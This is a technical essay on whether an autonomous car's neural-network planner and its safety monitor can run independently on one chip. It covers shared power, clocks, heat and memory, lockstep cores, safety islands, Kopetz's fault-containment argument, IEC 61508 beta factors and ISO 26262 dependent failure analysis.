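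The lidar comparison in the example probably doesn't need a GPU. Suppose the lidar delivers 2 million points per second, or 20,000 per check, and the proposed path has 50 points. Comparing every pair takes a million distance calculations. If a processor core takes a nanosecond for each, that adds 1 ms to the check, which is less than the 5 ms the monitor might wait for the GPU. Checking only points near the path would take less time.

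Simple geometric checks can't catch every dangerous path, such as one that runs a red light. A check that recognises lights or pedestrians in camera images will probably need its own neural network. ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications per image, so a core that manages 10 billion per second would need 0.4 seconds per image. Martín and colleagues give a related reason for sharing GPUs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, proposes having several different networks process the same input and vote on the result.

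This reply shows that some checks need an accelerator, but not that the whole monitor does. Engineers can keep the obstacle check on the processor cores and use the GPU's results only to trigger additional braking, never to cancel it. If a GPU result is late or missing, the car slows down or stops. With this design, the obstacle check keeps working after any GPU fault that leaves the processor cores and their memory intact.

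Wrong answers that arrive on time are harder to handle. For example, a faulty GPU could report a green light when the light is red. The monitor can regularly send test images with known correct results, although this finds lasting faults more reliably than brief ones. The additional network can also be wrong even without a hardware fault, and its developers lack methods for ASIL D, just as the developers of the driving network do.

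A carmaker could also run the additional check on a different accelerator. Thor has a separate vision processor, and DriveOS 7.2.5 provides a library of algorithms for it. If the driving network doesn't use that processor, the check and the network don't have to share SMs or time slices, though they still share DRAM and the chip's power supply.

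## Power, clock and heat, and whether one chip can hold two independent elements

A monitor with its own cores and a guaranteed share of the memory still depends on the chip's power supply, clock and cooling. Even when the network works correctly, it draws on the same supply and heats the same silicon. A fault in the supply or the clock can affect both programs directly, rather than spreading from one to the other.

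### How current, clock speed and heat reach the monitor

The wiring between the voltage regulator and the transistors has some resistance and inductance, so the voltage at the transistors drops when the current suddenly rises. As an illustration, suppose the accelerator abruptly draws 40 A more through a path with an effective impedance of one milliohm. The dip is then

40 A × 0.001 Ω = 40 mV,

or 5% of a 0.8 V supply. A network can cause such steps in normal operation, because some of its layers mostly wait for memory and others keep all the arithmetic circuits busy. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If a signal in the monitor's core arrives too late for the next clock edge, the core stores a wrong bit. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because it would faithfully store the wrong result. Designers leave a voltage margin for dips, so the danger comes from one that is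 deeper than they expected.

A longer rise in power has a different effect. When a chip reaches its power limit, its power management usually lowers the clock speed, as happened to the GPU of the Jetson Orin Nano in Martín and colleagues' tests. If the monitor's cores come under the same limit, they slow down too. With the clock at a fraction f of its normal speed and memory latency up by a factor k, the monitor's check takes

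1.8 ms / f + k × 1.2 ms.

At half speed and with the 2.25-fold latency measured on the GB10, the check takes 6.3 ms and still meets its deadline. If evictions also double the monitor's DRAM accesses, it takes 9 ms at half speed and 10.8 ms at a third. The monitor can therefore pass separate tests for memory traffic and clock speed but miss its deadline when heavy traffic and a slower clock coincide. They are likely to coincide because the same busy network causes both.

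Heat affects a chip over seconds or minutes. A chip's thermal design power is the most power it can safely dissipate continuously. In a paper on limiting peak power in mixed-criticality systems, Ranjbar, Hosseinghorban and colleagues (2021) write that if a chip exceeds this limit, its thermal management may stop or restart the system, making critical tasks miss their deadlines. Because the heat depends on total power, underestimating the power of one non-critical task can be enough to cause this.

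Placing the monitor at the far end of the chip from the network may not keep it cool. In *Thermal Modeling and Optimal Allocation of Avionics Safety-critical Tasks on Heterogeneous MPSoCs*, Hanzálek, Benedikt and colleagues (2025) measured temperatures on two boards with NXP's i.MX8QM and on an NVIDIA TX2. They found the temperatures of the computing elements so difficult to tell apart that they modelled each chip with a single temperature. Heat can also cause permanent damage. That is unlikely to break the network and the monitor in the same hour, but it raises p, the chance that the monitor is already broken when the network fails.

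A clock fault is harder to notice from inside the chip. Suppose the reference clock, from which the chip derives all its other clocks, drops to half speed. The monitor's timer still counts 10 ms between checks and 3 ms for each check, but these intervals now last 20 and 6 ms. The longest delay before a brake command grows from 13 to 26 ms, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 65 cm. Measurements that rely on the same reference clock show nothing wrong.

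Finally, both programs run on one piece of silicon, the substrate, inside one package. Analog Devices lists latch-up, local heating, package stress, vibration and electromagnetic interference among the causes that can affect two elements on a chip. Latch-up is an unintended path between supply and ground that keeps conducting until the power goes off. Stress from a plastic package can crack the chip's protective layer or deform its metal wiring.

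### Cascade or common cause

Most of these physical routes can carry either kind of dependent failure, depending on where the trouble starts.

| Event | A cascade if | A common cause if |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | A fault in the network's software or accelerator causes the current step that upsets the monitor | A faulty regulator upsets both |
| Clock lowered at the power limit | A runaway network uses up the power budget and slows the monitor | A wrongly set limit slows both |
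| Overheating | A runaway network heats the chip until the monitor stops | A broken fan or blocked radiator stops both |
| Clock fault | The network's software changes the monitor's clock settings | The shared reference stops or drifts |
| Substrate disturbance | A short circuit in the accelerator heats or disturbs the monitor's cores | A surge or a cracked chip damages both |

A network that works correctly can also cause a voltage dip or reach the power limit. As with memory traffic, analysts can answer Haworth's objection by treating the power supply as the first element to fail.

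The remedy depends on the classification. A power cap on the accelerator can stop a cascade that starts in the network, but it does not protect against a broken regulator. The running example needs protection against both because its network and monitor must be independent.

### Separate supplies, fixed clocks and power caps

The most direct way to separate the monitor's power supply is to give its part of the chip its own voltage regulator. This requires extra components and package pins, and circuits to convert signals between the two voltages. The two supplies usually still draw on the same power input to the board, and they may share a ground connection, where a large current from the accelerator can shift the voltage. A separate clock needs its own oscillator and circuits to pass signals safely between the two clocks. These circuits delay each signal slightly.

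The chip can at least monitor any resource that stays shared. A clock monitor counts the pulses of one clock during a fixed number of pulses of another, but it can't detect drift in a reference that both clocks share, because their ratio stays the same. Most voltage monitors react too slowly to prevent errors, because a core running at 1 GHz can store a wrong bit within a nanosecond. When the monitor raises an alarm, the car must therefore treat the latest results as unreliable, or stop.

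Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018) calls on-chip supply monitors and watchdogs "diagnostics of last resort". IEC 61508 does not require such diagnostics to be on a separate chip, but some external assessors do.

Aircraft makers avoid the clock problem by fixing the frequency. According to Hanzálek and colleagues, changing voltage and frequency during operation increases failure rates, and certification requirements typically forbid it. Ranjbar and colleagues add that switching takes time, which can make a critical task late. With a fixed frequency, the cooling must handle the heaviest load, and the emergency shutdown remains as a backup. Rearranging the work helps a little, as chip temperature differed by up to 5.5 °C across the allocation methods that Hanzálek and colleagues tested.

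A power cap lets engineers keep the monitor's clock fixed and slow only the accelerator. The power that transistors use for switching is proportional to

V² × f,

where V is the voltage and f the clock frequency. Lowering both by 20% cuts this part of the power to 0.8³, or about half. Calculations then take 25% longer, but a language model that mostly waits for memory would lose less speed. The network's operating system must not be able to lift the cap.

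Ranjbar and colleagues manage power through scheduling instead. Before the system runs, their method prepares a tree of schedules covering every combination of overruns and faults it has to tolerate, and the system switches between them as overruns and faults occur. They measured task power on one core of an ODROID board and simulated the temperatures. Their method lowered peak power by 17% on average and maximum temperature by 14.9 °C compared with an earlier method. It found a valid schedule for 74% of the task sets. It covers identical processor cores and needs a pessimistic power figure for every task, critical or not. Nobody has such a figure at ASIL D for a QM network on a GPU, so a hardware-enforced power cap is easier to defend.

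### Time-shifted lockstep

Duplication can protect the monitor's own cores. In dual-core lockstep, two identical cores run the same program and a comparator checks that their outputs agree. Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023) explain in *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* that one core runs slightly behind the other so that the two are at different points in the program at any instant. A voltage dip that hits both at once should therefore cause different errors, which the comparator detects. *On the Risk of Fault Coupling over the Chip Substrate* examines the remaining risk that one physical disturbance affects both cores in the same way. Its experiments highlight how closely the effects must coincide in place and time.

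Lockstep uses two cores to do the work of one. If the monitor in the running example has split its calculations evenly between its two cores, pairing them in lockstep would double the 1.8 ms of work to 3.6 ms, and a check would take 4.8 ms. Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications*, measured this slowdown on Carfield, the open research chip on which Benz and colleagues tested their regulator. Its neural network accelerator has twelve small cores that software can switch between independent work and lockstep. Matrix multiplication took 1.89 times as long with the cores in pairs and 2.85 times as long in groups of three. After an error, the hardware restored a faulty core in as few as 24 clock cycles, or about 27 ns at its top speed.

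Comparing the two cores' outputs does not detect every fault. Both cores miss the deadline together if memory is slow, and both compute the same wrong result from wrong radar data. If the power supply fails, the comparator may stop as well.

The argument for lockstep also does not carry over to the network and its monitor. When two cores run in lockstep, their comparator misses an error only if both cores make the same error at the same step. The network and monitor do different jobs, so no comparator checks one against the other, and their failures can be dangerous without coinciding so closely. A disturbance that crashes the monitor is dangerous if the network makes an error at any time before someone notices the crash.

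### Safety islands

A safety island combines several of these measures in one small part of the chip. Abella and colleagues write that an island can run safety software, as an ordinary microcontroller does, or supervise the large processor, for instance with watchdogs, performance counters and tests. They propose an island built from open-source RISC-V components that would do both.

Their proposal also addresses how closely to connect the island to the rest of the chip. An island attached directly to the interconnects can observe traffic in detail and react almost immediately, but it has to be designed for that chip. An island behind a standard interface is easier to reuse, but it cannot observe some of the traffic and its commands take longer. In the running example, cutting off the GPU's memory traffic 4 ms before the deadline would need a fairly close connection. That connection also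 gives faults another path to the island.

NVIDIA's Thor has a Functional Safety Island with its own redundant processors and onboard memory. In a February 2026 brief for its IGX robotics platform, NVIDIA says the island has its own power rail and clocks, "to be maximally independent" of the rest of the chip, though it still shares the silicon and the package. NVIDIA rates the chip's protection against random hardware failures at ASIL B under ISO 26262, although the development process complies with requirements up to ASIL D. Under IEC 61508, which uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, the corresponding ratings are SIL 2 for the chip and SIL 3 for the island. Decomposition does not relax the requirements on random failures, so a carmaker with an ASIL D safety goal needs more protection than the main part of the chip provides.

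Carfield has a safe domain with three cores in lockstep, so two correct cores can outvote a faulty one. The domain's private memory has error correction, and an interrupt reaches its software in six clock cycles. Private memory is valuable on this chip because unregulated traffic can slow tasks that use external memory. In one test, it made such a task on the ordinary cores take 225 times as long. The chip has three clock domains, each with its own clock generator. Garofalo and colleagues do not describe a separate power supply for the safe domain. Every domain has access to the same interconnect and 1 MB of shared on-chip memory.

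| Where the monitor runs | What it no longer shares with the network | What remains common |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved cores on the SoC | Processor cores | Supply, clock source, DRAM, silicon, package, cooling |
| Carfield's safe domain | Cores and working memory | Interconnect and shared memory for outside data, silicon, package, cooling |
| Thor's safety island | Cores, working memory, power rail, clocks | Silicon, package, cooling, power input to the board |
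| A separate die in the same package | The piece of silicon as well | Package, cooling, power input to the board |
| A microcontroller on the same board | The package as well | Board and its power input |
| A second control unit | The board as well | The vehicle's battery, and possibly sensors |

Wherever the monitor runs, it needs the network's path and the radar data, so even an island with private memory is exposed to delays and errors in whatever delivers them.

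### Kopetz's argument

Hermann Kopetz of TU Wien rejects the idea that any part of a chip can independently check the rest. He developed the Time-Triggered Architecture for systems such as brake-by-wire, which have no mechanical backup if the computers fail. Such a system may be required to fail no more than once in a billion hours, while a single chip fails perhaps a thousand times as often. The safety case therefore rests on the assumption that different parts fail independently.

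Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, divides a system into fault-containment regions, each of which is assumed to fail independently of the others. His argument has three premises:

1. An error detector must be in a different region from the part it checks.
2. Subsystems belong to the same region if they share a resource that a single fault can affect.
3. Everything on one chip shares its physical position, production process and mask, bulk material, supply and earthing, and timing source. Designers can remove some of these dependencies but not all.

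He concludes that a chip is one region that can fail in any manner whatever, and that no detector on it is independent.

The need for a separate detector is widely accepted. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), a post on an embedded-software blog, draws on earlier work on fault-tolerant computers to conclude that if a region can produce erroneous data, a separate region has to detect it. Kopetz also supports this with tests in which researchers injected faults into nodes and recorded how often a failing node sent messages at the wrong time instead of falling silent. Without a detector, this happened in roughly one failure in 50. With a local guardian, a circuit that blocks messages outside a node's time slot, it happened in about one in 1,000. With a separate central guardian, the researchers had observed no cases. These ratios cover only timing, so they do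 not measure how often a chip would send a wrong path on time.

Failures "in any manner" can include cases such as a weak power supply making a chip send a brake command whose voltage or timing is just outside the specification. Kopetz describes a car in which the two left brakes accept such a message and the two right brakes reject it, so the car turns instead of slowing in a straight line. A monitor on the failing chip could not prevent this, since its calculations may have been correct.

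The second premise is more doubtful, because it treats separation as all or nothing. Two chips on one board share a power input, and two boards in one car share a battery, so a strict reading would make the whole car a single region. Engineers who accept two chips as independent have already judged some shared resources tolerable, and they could make the same judgement about parts of a chip.

As for the third premise, Thor's island removes the shared power rail and clocks from Kopetz's list. The shared mask is a weaker objection than it looks, because two chips of the same model also come from the same mask. A flaw in the mask also may not affect both programs, since an accelerator and a processor core are different circuits. The two programs still share a position and bulk material, so no layout protects both if the chip cracks or its package overheats.

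Kopetz accepts putting different functions on one chip, and his own architecture includes a chip that runs safety-critical and ordinary software in separate partitions. A music player could share a chip with the monitor if it ran in a separate partition. He objects to the driving network sharing a chip with the monitor, because the monitor would then have to catch the errors of the chip it runs on.

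### What Annex E permits

IEC 61508 takes a more permissive view. Annex E of its second part allows two redundant channels on one chip, subject to conditions that began as a German proposal. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), an account by the German occupational-safety institute that supported the proposal, lists the main ones:

- The channels occupy physically separate blocks with a minimum distance between them.
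- Measures such as a dedicated supply for each block prevent them from influencing each other through the supply.
- Each channel's diagnostics cover at least 60% of its dangerous faults, and must respond to a temperature rise caused by a chip defect.
- Supply lines run symmetrically, and the interfaces do not cross.

Designers also have to estimate a beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that a common cause produces in both channels. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* gives the rate of such joint failures as

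λ_cc = β × λ,

where λ is the failure rate of one channel. Annex E requires an on-chip β below 25%. This is a loose limit compared with the 0.5% to 5% that exida quotes from another part of the standard for programmable electronic equipment. A design at the Annex E limit would lose both channels in a quarter of all channel failures.

Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues that a fixed limit makes little sense, since the danger also depends on λ and on how many joint failures the system detects. If d is the fraction detected in time, the condition is roughly

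β × λ × (1 − d) ≤ permitted rate.

SIL 3 permits 100 FIT, or 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. With β = 0.25 and no detection, λ can be at most 400 FIT, the figure Kanekawa gives. If λ is lower, a larger β could still meet the target.

The same β leaves less margin under ISO 26262. ASIL D permits 10 FIT, so λ could be at most 40 FIT without detection. With 90% detection, it could again be 400 FIT. Transient faults require a higher detection rate. Kopetz assumed in 2004 that a chip might have up to 10,000 FIT of transient failures that do not stop its output. If a quarter of those affected both the network and the monitor, something else would have to detect 99.6% of the joint failures to stay within 10 FIT.

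The beta factor (β) differs from c, the chance that an event behind a network failure also disables the monitor, because most network failures are wrong paths that involve no hardware fault. At 400 FIT and β = 0.25, joint hardware failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the network needs stopping 0.01 times per hour, these failures contribute 10⁻⁵ to c. That is far below the β of 0.25, but ten times what the earlier target of 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour allows.

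### Whether Annex E fits a network and a monitor

Analog Devices says Annex E seems to have been written for dual lockstep microcontrollers. The annex has no guidance for analogue circuits, for redundant circuits of different designs, or for a function and the on-chip diagnostics that check it. The last case is closest to a network and its monitor. A chipmaker can use the annex to support a pair of lockstep cores inside the monitor, but must argue by analogy to apply it to the network and monitor. IFA says that cautious safety engineering traditionally rules out on-chip redundancy where risks are particularly high.

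Part 11 of ISO 26262, which covers semiconductors, uses dependent failure analysis to decide whether two elements on one chip are sufficiently independent. Infineon describes this analysis as qualitative in the automotive standard, whereas IEC 61508 quantifies it with the beta factor. A carmaker therefore has no numerical threshold to meet. It has to identify each shared cause of failure and explain why the measures against it are sufficient, which leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

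Supporters of integration also reply to Kopetz that on-chip diagnostics usually differ in design from the circuits they check, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Analog Devices adds that interference, supply problems or overheating would probably affect two separate chips as well. That is persuasive for two chips side by side on the same supply, but it applies much less to a microcontroller with its own supply and cooling. A difference in design also doesn't remove the risk, because the monitor only has to stop responding to leave the network unchecked.

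The other reply is that integration reduces the number of parts that can fail. In Analog Devices' example, two chips with half a million transistors each have a combined failure rate of 140 FIT, while one chip with a million transistors has 80 FIT. But a monitor's value depends on how rarely it fails together with the network it monitors. If each half of the single chip accounts for 40 FIT and β is 0.25, joint failures occur at 10 FIT. If the separate chips have 70 FIT each and β is 0.05, the rate is 3.5 FIT. With these figures, integration improves overall reliability but almost triples the rate of joint failures. The single chip would have a lower joint failure rate than the pair only if its β were below about 9%.

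Guardians ideally have their own clock and power supply and sit at a distance from the node they protect. In *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, Kopetz and Bauer judged this too expensive for mass-market products, because every node would need three chip packages, three clocks and three power supplies. Their prototype had the guardians on the same die as the node. They considered that sufficient for a machine that can stop safely, because the architecture can detect when its fault assumptions no longer hold and then bring the machine to a safe state. For machines that must keep operating, they recommended separate central guardians.

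In the running example, the monitor can therefore share a chip with the network if a device outside the chip reliably stops the car when the chip fails. That device has to handle every chip failure that could disable the monitor.

### A supervisor chip or a second SoC

Makers of large driving chips have generally provided for a separate safety microcontroller. Abella and colleagues cite NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin and Intel's Go platform, which both include an Infineon AURIX microcontroller developed to ASIL D. In addition to the island inside Thor, NVIDIA's IGX platform has an independent safety microcontroller on the carrier board that monitors faults and triggers the safety response. Abella and colleagues consider this arrangement suitable for machines with a safe state if the microcontroller can manage all errors of both chips in time.

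That condition is hard to meet if the supervisor only checks that the chip is running. Such a supervisor can detect a missing or late response, a wrong voltage or a high temperature, but it can't detect that an on-chip monitor keeps reporting "all clear" based on corrupted radar data.

Engineers can close this gap by moving the obstacle check to the microcontroller and connecting the radar directly to it. The check needs little data. A path of 50 points at 16 bytes each is 800 bytes, which takes 0.64 ms to send over a link of 10 megabits per second. But on a microcontroller a fifth as fast as the monitor's present cores, the calculation would take 9 ms instead of 1.8 ms, so engineers might have to simplify the check or run it less often. The network's memory traffic, current steps and heat would barely affect the check on the microcontroller. Checks that need camera images would have to stay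 on the large chip.

Like the watchdog, the microcontroller needs its own regulator and clock, and a direct line to the brake controller. One microcontroller can supervise several large chips, which spreads its cost. Kopetz and Bauer make the same point about their central guardians, with which a ten-node system needs 12 packages instead of the 30 it needs with separate guardians at each node.

A drone, or a car that must not stop in a tunnel, needs a second computer that can continue to steer, not just a supervisor that can stop the machine. Stoffel (2025), in a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, starts from the problem that the available machine learning chips do not reach the safety level that autonomous vehicles require. A second SoC on its own control unit could take over the steering, but the maker would have to pay for its memory, power supply and cooling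 system as well as the chip. Two chips of the same model also share any design error, even on separate boards.

According to Kopetz, tolerating one failure takes two computers if a faulty one always falls silent, three if the computers stay synchronised, and four if they can fail in any manner. If there are only two and the faulty one keeps sending plausible but wrong paths, the brake controller receives two conflicting commands and cannot tell from the conflict alone which is right. A car with two SoCs therefore still needs a monitor for each, and each monitor must be able to silence its SoC after that SoC fails.

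## What dependent failure analysis under ISO 26262 requires

A carmaker that keeps the network and the monitor on one chip has to justify everything they share. Under ISO 26262, it does this through dependent failure analysis, a search for single events or causes that could defeat a required independence or freedom from interference. Reviewers use the documented analysis to decide whether the network may keep its QM(D) rating.

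### Requirements and guidance

Three parts of ISO 26262 address dependent failure analysis, and about half of the relevant text is guidance that a carmaker may replace with its own method.

| Text | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 9, clause 5 | Decomposition of a safety requirement | Requirements |
| Part 9, clause 6 | Coexistence of parts with different ASILs | Requirements |
| Part 9, clause 7 | Analysis of dependent failures | Requirements |
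| Part 9, Annex C | A framework for finding dependent failures | Guidance |
| Part 6, Annex D | Interference between programs | Guidance |
| Part 11, section 4.7 | Dependent failures within a chip | Guidance |

Annex D of ISO 26262 Part 6 sorts interference into three groups. "Timing and execution" covers a program that blocks another or uses up its time, "memory" covers corruption such as stray writes, and "exchange of information" covers messages that arrive late, damaged or not at all. If a neural network takes memory bandwidth that the safety monitor needs, the interference belongs under timing, because the monitor's data stays correct but arrives late.

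ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018) has about 14 pages on dependent failure analysis for chips and another 14 of worked examples, including failures that pass between software and hardware. But ISO gives the whole part "an informative character only" and accepts that other interpretations are possible.

Notes and examples in the binding clauses are guidance, not requirements, according to the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011). A carmaker may also leave a requirement unmet if it records a rationale and has it assessed.

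Under clause 5 of that edition, the network in the running example receives its own safety requirement, such as proposing only paths that keep clear of obstacles, although ordinary quality management can be enough to develop the network. Engineers who split a requirement between two programs must also check independence at the level of the whole system. A good hypervisor is therefore not sufficient evidence of independence, since the two programs may still share a power supply.

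Decomposition also does not generally extend to the element that switches between channels. In the running example, this element is the brake controller logic that lets the monitor's brake command override the network's path, and it stays at ASIL D. Finally, if switching an element off cannot prevent the violation, the carmaker must show that the independent elements are available often enough. This applies to the monitor, because switching it off leaves the network in control.

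### Pairs, causes and measures

The analysis starts by listing pairs of elements and the property each pair needs. Engineers can easily miss pairs that do not include the network.

| Pair | Property needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network and monitor | Independence | The network's QM(D) rating comes from decomposition |
| Music player and monitor | Freedom from interference | The player only shares the chip |
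| Monitor and watchdog | Independence | The watchdog has to act when the monitor cannot |
| The monitor's two lockstep cores | Independence | The comparator misses an error that both cores make |

For each pair, engineers then look for dependent failure initiators, or shared root causes. ISO sells the text of the standard, but Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project that is building a common software platform for cars, publishes its own working documents for this step. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators* lists 35 causes in five groups:

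- **Shared resources** (8 causes), such as the operating system, libraries and allocated memory.
- **Communication** (7), such as lost, late or corrupted messages and a blocked channel.
- **Shared inputs** (4), such as configuration data or a sensor value that several functions read.
- **Unintended impact** (12), such as deadlocks, stack overflows and access to another program's memory.
- **Development** (4), such as the same people or the same programming tools.

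S-CORE tells engineers to add any missing causes. It also rates each cause's importance to help them prioritise, but all 35 ratings are "Medium", so they don't show which causes to address first.

Next, engineers judge whether each cause is plausible, meaning that a reasonably foreseeable event could trigger it and defeat the property the pair needs. The form in Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform DFA (Dependent Failure Analysis)* requires a "yes" or "no" for every cause, with a written reason for each "no" and a link to a full entry for each "yes".

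The quality of the analysis depends heavily on those reasons. In Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Analysis Guidelines* (2025), one model answer rules out shared global variables on the grounds that the programming language Rust does not allow them. Rust does allow global constants and variables, but restricts how a program may change them. Although this is a teaching example and not an error in a car, it shows how an analyst could dismiss a possible cause of failure for a reason that sounds technical but is wrong.

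For each plausible cause, engineers choose a measure. Some measures prevent the failure, for example by giving the monitor its own voltage regulator. Others, such as a watchdog, detect the cause's effect and bring the car to a safe state. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Analysis Checklist* has the reviewer confirm that each measure acts directly on the failure and reduces the risk "to an acceptable level", but it doesn't define that level.

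Under Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Analysis Process Requirements*, at least one of the requirements behind a measure must have the same ASIL as the element under analysis or a higher one. For the ASIL D monitor, this excludes any row that relies only on software in the network's Linux system, such as MemGuard.

Engineers then have to show that the measures work, mostly through tests and design reviews, and record what remains unresolved. S-CORE's form has fields for the effect of the failure, the measure, an argument, and whether the measure is sufficient. If it isn't, the engineer opens an issue in the project's tracker. The analysis is finished when every plausible cause has a sufficient measure, but a design change can reopen it.

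### The running example as a table

The table below applies this procedure to the network and its monitor. In the assumed design, each runs in its own virtual machine on an ASIL D hypervisor, the monitor does not use the GPU, and the watchdog is on a separate microcontroller. The codes come from S-CORE.

| Shared cause | S-CORE code | How it could defeat the monitor or both | Main measure | What remains |
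|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | SR_01_05 | Linux crashes and the monitor stops with it | A separate operating system for the monitor | Both depend on the hypervisor |
| Library | SR_01_02 | One mathematical bug spoils the path and the check | A different library for the monitor, suitable for ASIL D | Both libraries may use the same published algorithm |
| Memory | SR_01_10, UI_01_02 | A stray write changes a distance limit | Hypervisor tables and IOMMU | Bit flips that error correction misses |
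| Execution time | SR_01_09 | Heavy memory traffic makes the check late | Bandwidth limits and the watchdog | Unnecessary stops |
| Configuration data | SR_01_07, SI_01_02 | Both use the same wrong vehicle width | Separate measurement and a separate copy | An error in the original drawing |
| Accelerator driver | SR_01_04 | A hung driver holds a lock that the monitor needs | The monitor never waits for the driver | A GPU reset may disturb shared memory |
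| Power supply | None | A voltage dip corrupts the path and the check | A separate regulator for the monitor's part of the chip | The power input to the board |
| Clock | None | A slow reference clock stretches every interval | A watchdog with its own oscillator | Drift too small to detect |
| Temperature | None | A failed fan overheats the whole chip | A sensor that triggers an early stop | Sudden damage to the package |
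| Team and tools | SC_01_02, SC_01_03 | One compiler fault or one misreading affects both programs | Separate teams and compilers | A mistake in the shared specification |

The configuration row covers errors that can mislead the network and the monitor together. If one file gives the car's width as 1.7 metres when it is 1.9, the network may choose a gap that is too narrow and the monitor will approve it. Both programs are running correctly, so memory protection has nothing to block, and every check finishes on time, so the watchdog does not trigger. A misaligned radar has the same effect if the network and the monitor both use it. S-CORE would list that under shared inputs, and the remedy is a second sensor or a check of the radar's alignment.

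The library row depends on what "shared" means. Two virtual machines with their own copies of a library cannot corrupt each other through it, so the copies preserve freedom from interference. Both copies still contain any bug in the library, which threatens independence.

S-CORE has no codes for the power supply, the clock or temperature because it analyses only software. Its overview of ISO 26262 leaves hardware development to the hardware provider and puts Part 11 outside the project's scope. That division is sensible for a software project, but a complete S-CORE form can have "sufficient" in every row and still omit the causes most likely to make two programs on one chip fail together.

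Memory bandwidth and the last-level cache have no code of their own either. The list includes "CPU time depletion" and "memory depletion", but the monitor can have all its processor time and memory and still wait for data. An engineer could enter this problem under execution time, as in the table, or under "Other HW unavailability", but might omit it if they treat the list as complete.

A full entry for the execution-time row could read as follows:

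1. **Effect.** The network's memory traffic delays the check past its 10 ms deadline, and a bad path goes unchecked.
2. **Measures.** A bandwidth limit keeps normal traffic within a budget. An ASIL D requirement makes the watchdog stop the car if a check has not finished after 10 ms.
3. **Argument.** Zhang and Ma's measured rise in memory latency, 2.25-fold on similar hardware, is well below the 6.8-fold rise that the check can tolerate. If the rise is ever larger than that, the watchdog acts.
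4. **Sufficient.** Yes, provided tests on the actual chip confirm the latency and the watchdog's reaction.

This argument relies mostly on the watchdog. Without it, the entry would depend on a latency measured on a different chip with a different network, and "sufficient" would be hard to defend at ASIL D.

### Assumptions that pass between companies

No single company can fill in the whole table. A chipmaker usually develops a chip before knowing which car will use it, so it makes assumptions about how customers will connect and configure the chip. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context, and the chipmaker lists its assumptions of use in a safety manual. The carmaker and its suppliers then have to confirm that each assumption is true in their system.

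In an example in Part 11, a memory corrects single-bit errors and reports them to the processor, and the chipmaker assumes that a software driver will handle the reports. The system's developers omit the driver for performance reasons, so part of the chip's safety analysis no longer applies, even though the chip is unchanged.

S-CORE's form allows the same transfer of work, because the "measure" in a row can be an assumption that the customer must fulfil. A software supplier can therefore mark a row "sufficient" before the protection exists. The carmaker then has to reopen every such row and name the part of the car that fulfils the assumption.

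Disputes over these assumptions have become more important in China. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026) describes three mandatory standards, for emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, that make a review of functional-safety documents a condition of approval, alongside track and road tests. None has a clause specifically about chips, but they refer to GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262, so the safety requirements pass down to the driving SoC, the microcontroller and the power-management chip.

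The functional safety team at the chipmaker NOVOSENSE told 董 that most arguments concern assumptions of use. Often, a chipmaker supports its product up to ASIL C and the customer puts it in an ASIL D controller. NOVOSENSE does not rule this out, but the customer has to decompose the requirement or add safety mechanisms, and supply the evidence for them.

In another NOVOSENSE example, which could easily arise with a network and a monitor, the safety manual assumes an external watchdog but the project uses one inside the chip. The chipmaker's fault detection figures are then invalid for that car, even though the chip is unchanged and the arithmetic is correct. NOVOSENSE recommends a written agreement stating who delivers each document and who confirms each assumption.

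### Why the result has no probability

The analysis ends in a series of judgements that the measures are sufficient. S-CORE's form has no field for a probability, and nobody could give one for software causes. A bug in a shared library causes a failure whenever a particular input occurs, rather than through wear at a known rate, and the frequency of that input is unknown.

Hardware is a partial exception, since engineers still have to include a failing regulator or oscillator in their calculations of random hardware failures.

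The most common complaint about this approach is that it invites form-filling. Ward, who heads functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, saw "tick box" mentalities in the industry even though the standard describes what to achieve but often not how to achieve it. Ladkin's doubt about impact analysis under IEC 61508 also applies here, because a cause nobody thought of leaves no empty row for a reviewer to notice.

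The judgements also do not add up to a total. The hazard-rate calculation earlier allowed the monitor to be missing in one in a million network failures. If each of the ten rows received an equal share of that allowance, one row could account for one in ten million. With a network that needs stopping 0.01 times per hour, this gives

0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

or 1 FIT. Ten reviewers could each accept a small remaining risk of 20 FIT, and the system would exceed its allowance twentyfold without a "no" in any row.

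Defenders of the qualitative method can reply that a number would often be worse than none. Engineers usually estimate the beta factor of IEC 61508, for example, by awarding points for design measures, so the figure looks like a measurement but still depends on judgement. A written reason is easier to challenge than a β of 12% because it makes specific claims that a reviewer can check. A reviewer who knows Rust can refute the claim about global variables in a minute.

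This defence is convincing for software causes but much less so for hardware causes. For example, if a regulator that supplies both programs fails at 50 FIT, it exceeds its 1 FIT share unless the car reaches a safe state in at least 98% of those failures. Engineers can test whether the brake controller achieves this. Unlike S-CORE's uniform "Medium", such an estimate shows which rows need the most work, even if the final decision remains a judgement.

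Eclipse S-CORE offers a method for dependent failure analysis, but its analysis of its own platform was still a draft in June 2026, with placeholders instead of entries.

### If independence fails

Without sufficient independence, both elements must meet the original ASIL D. The monitor's requirement stays the same, but the network and the Linux system, drivers and libraries it needs to produce a path must all meet ASIL D.

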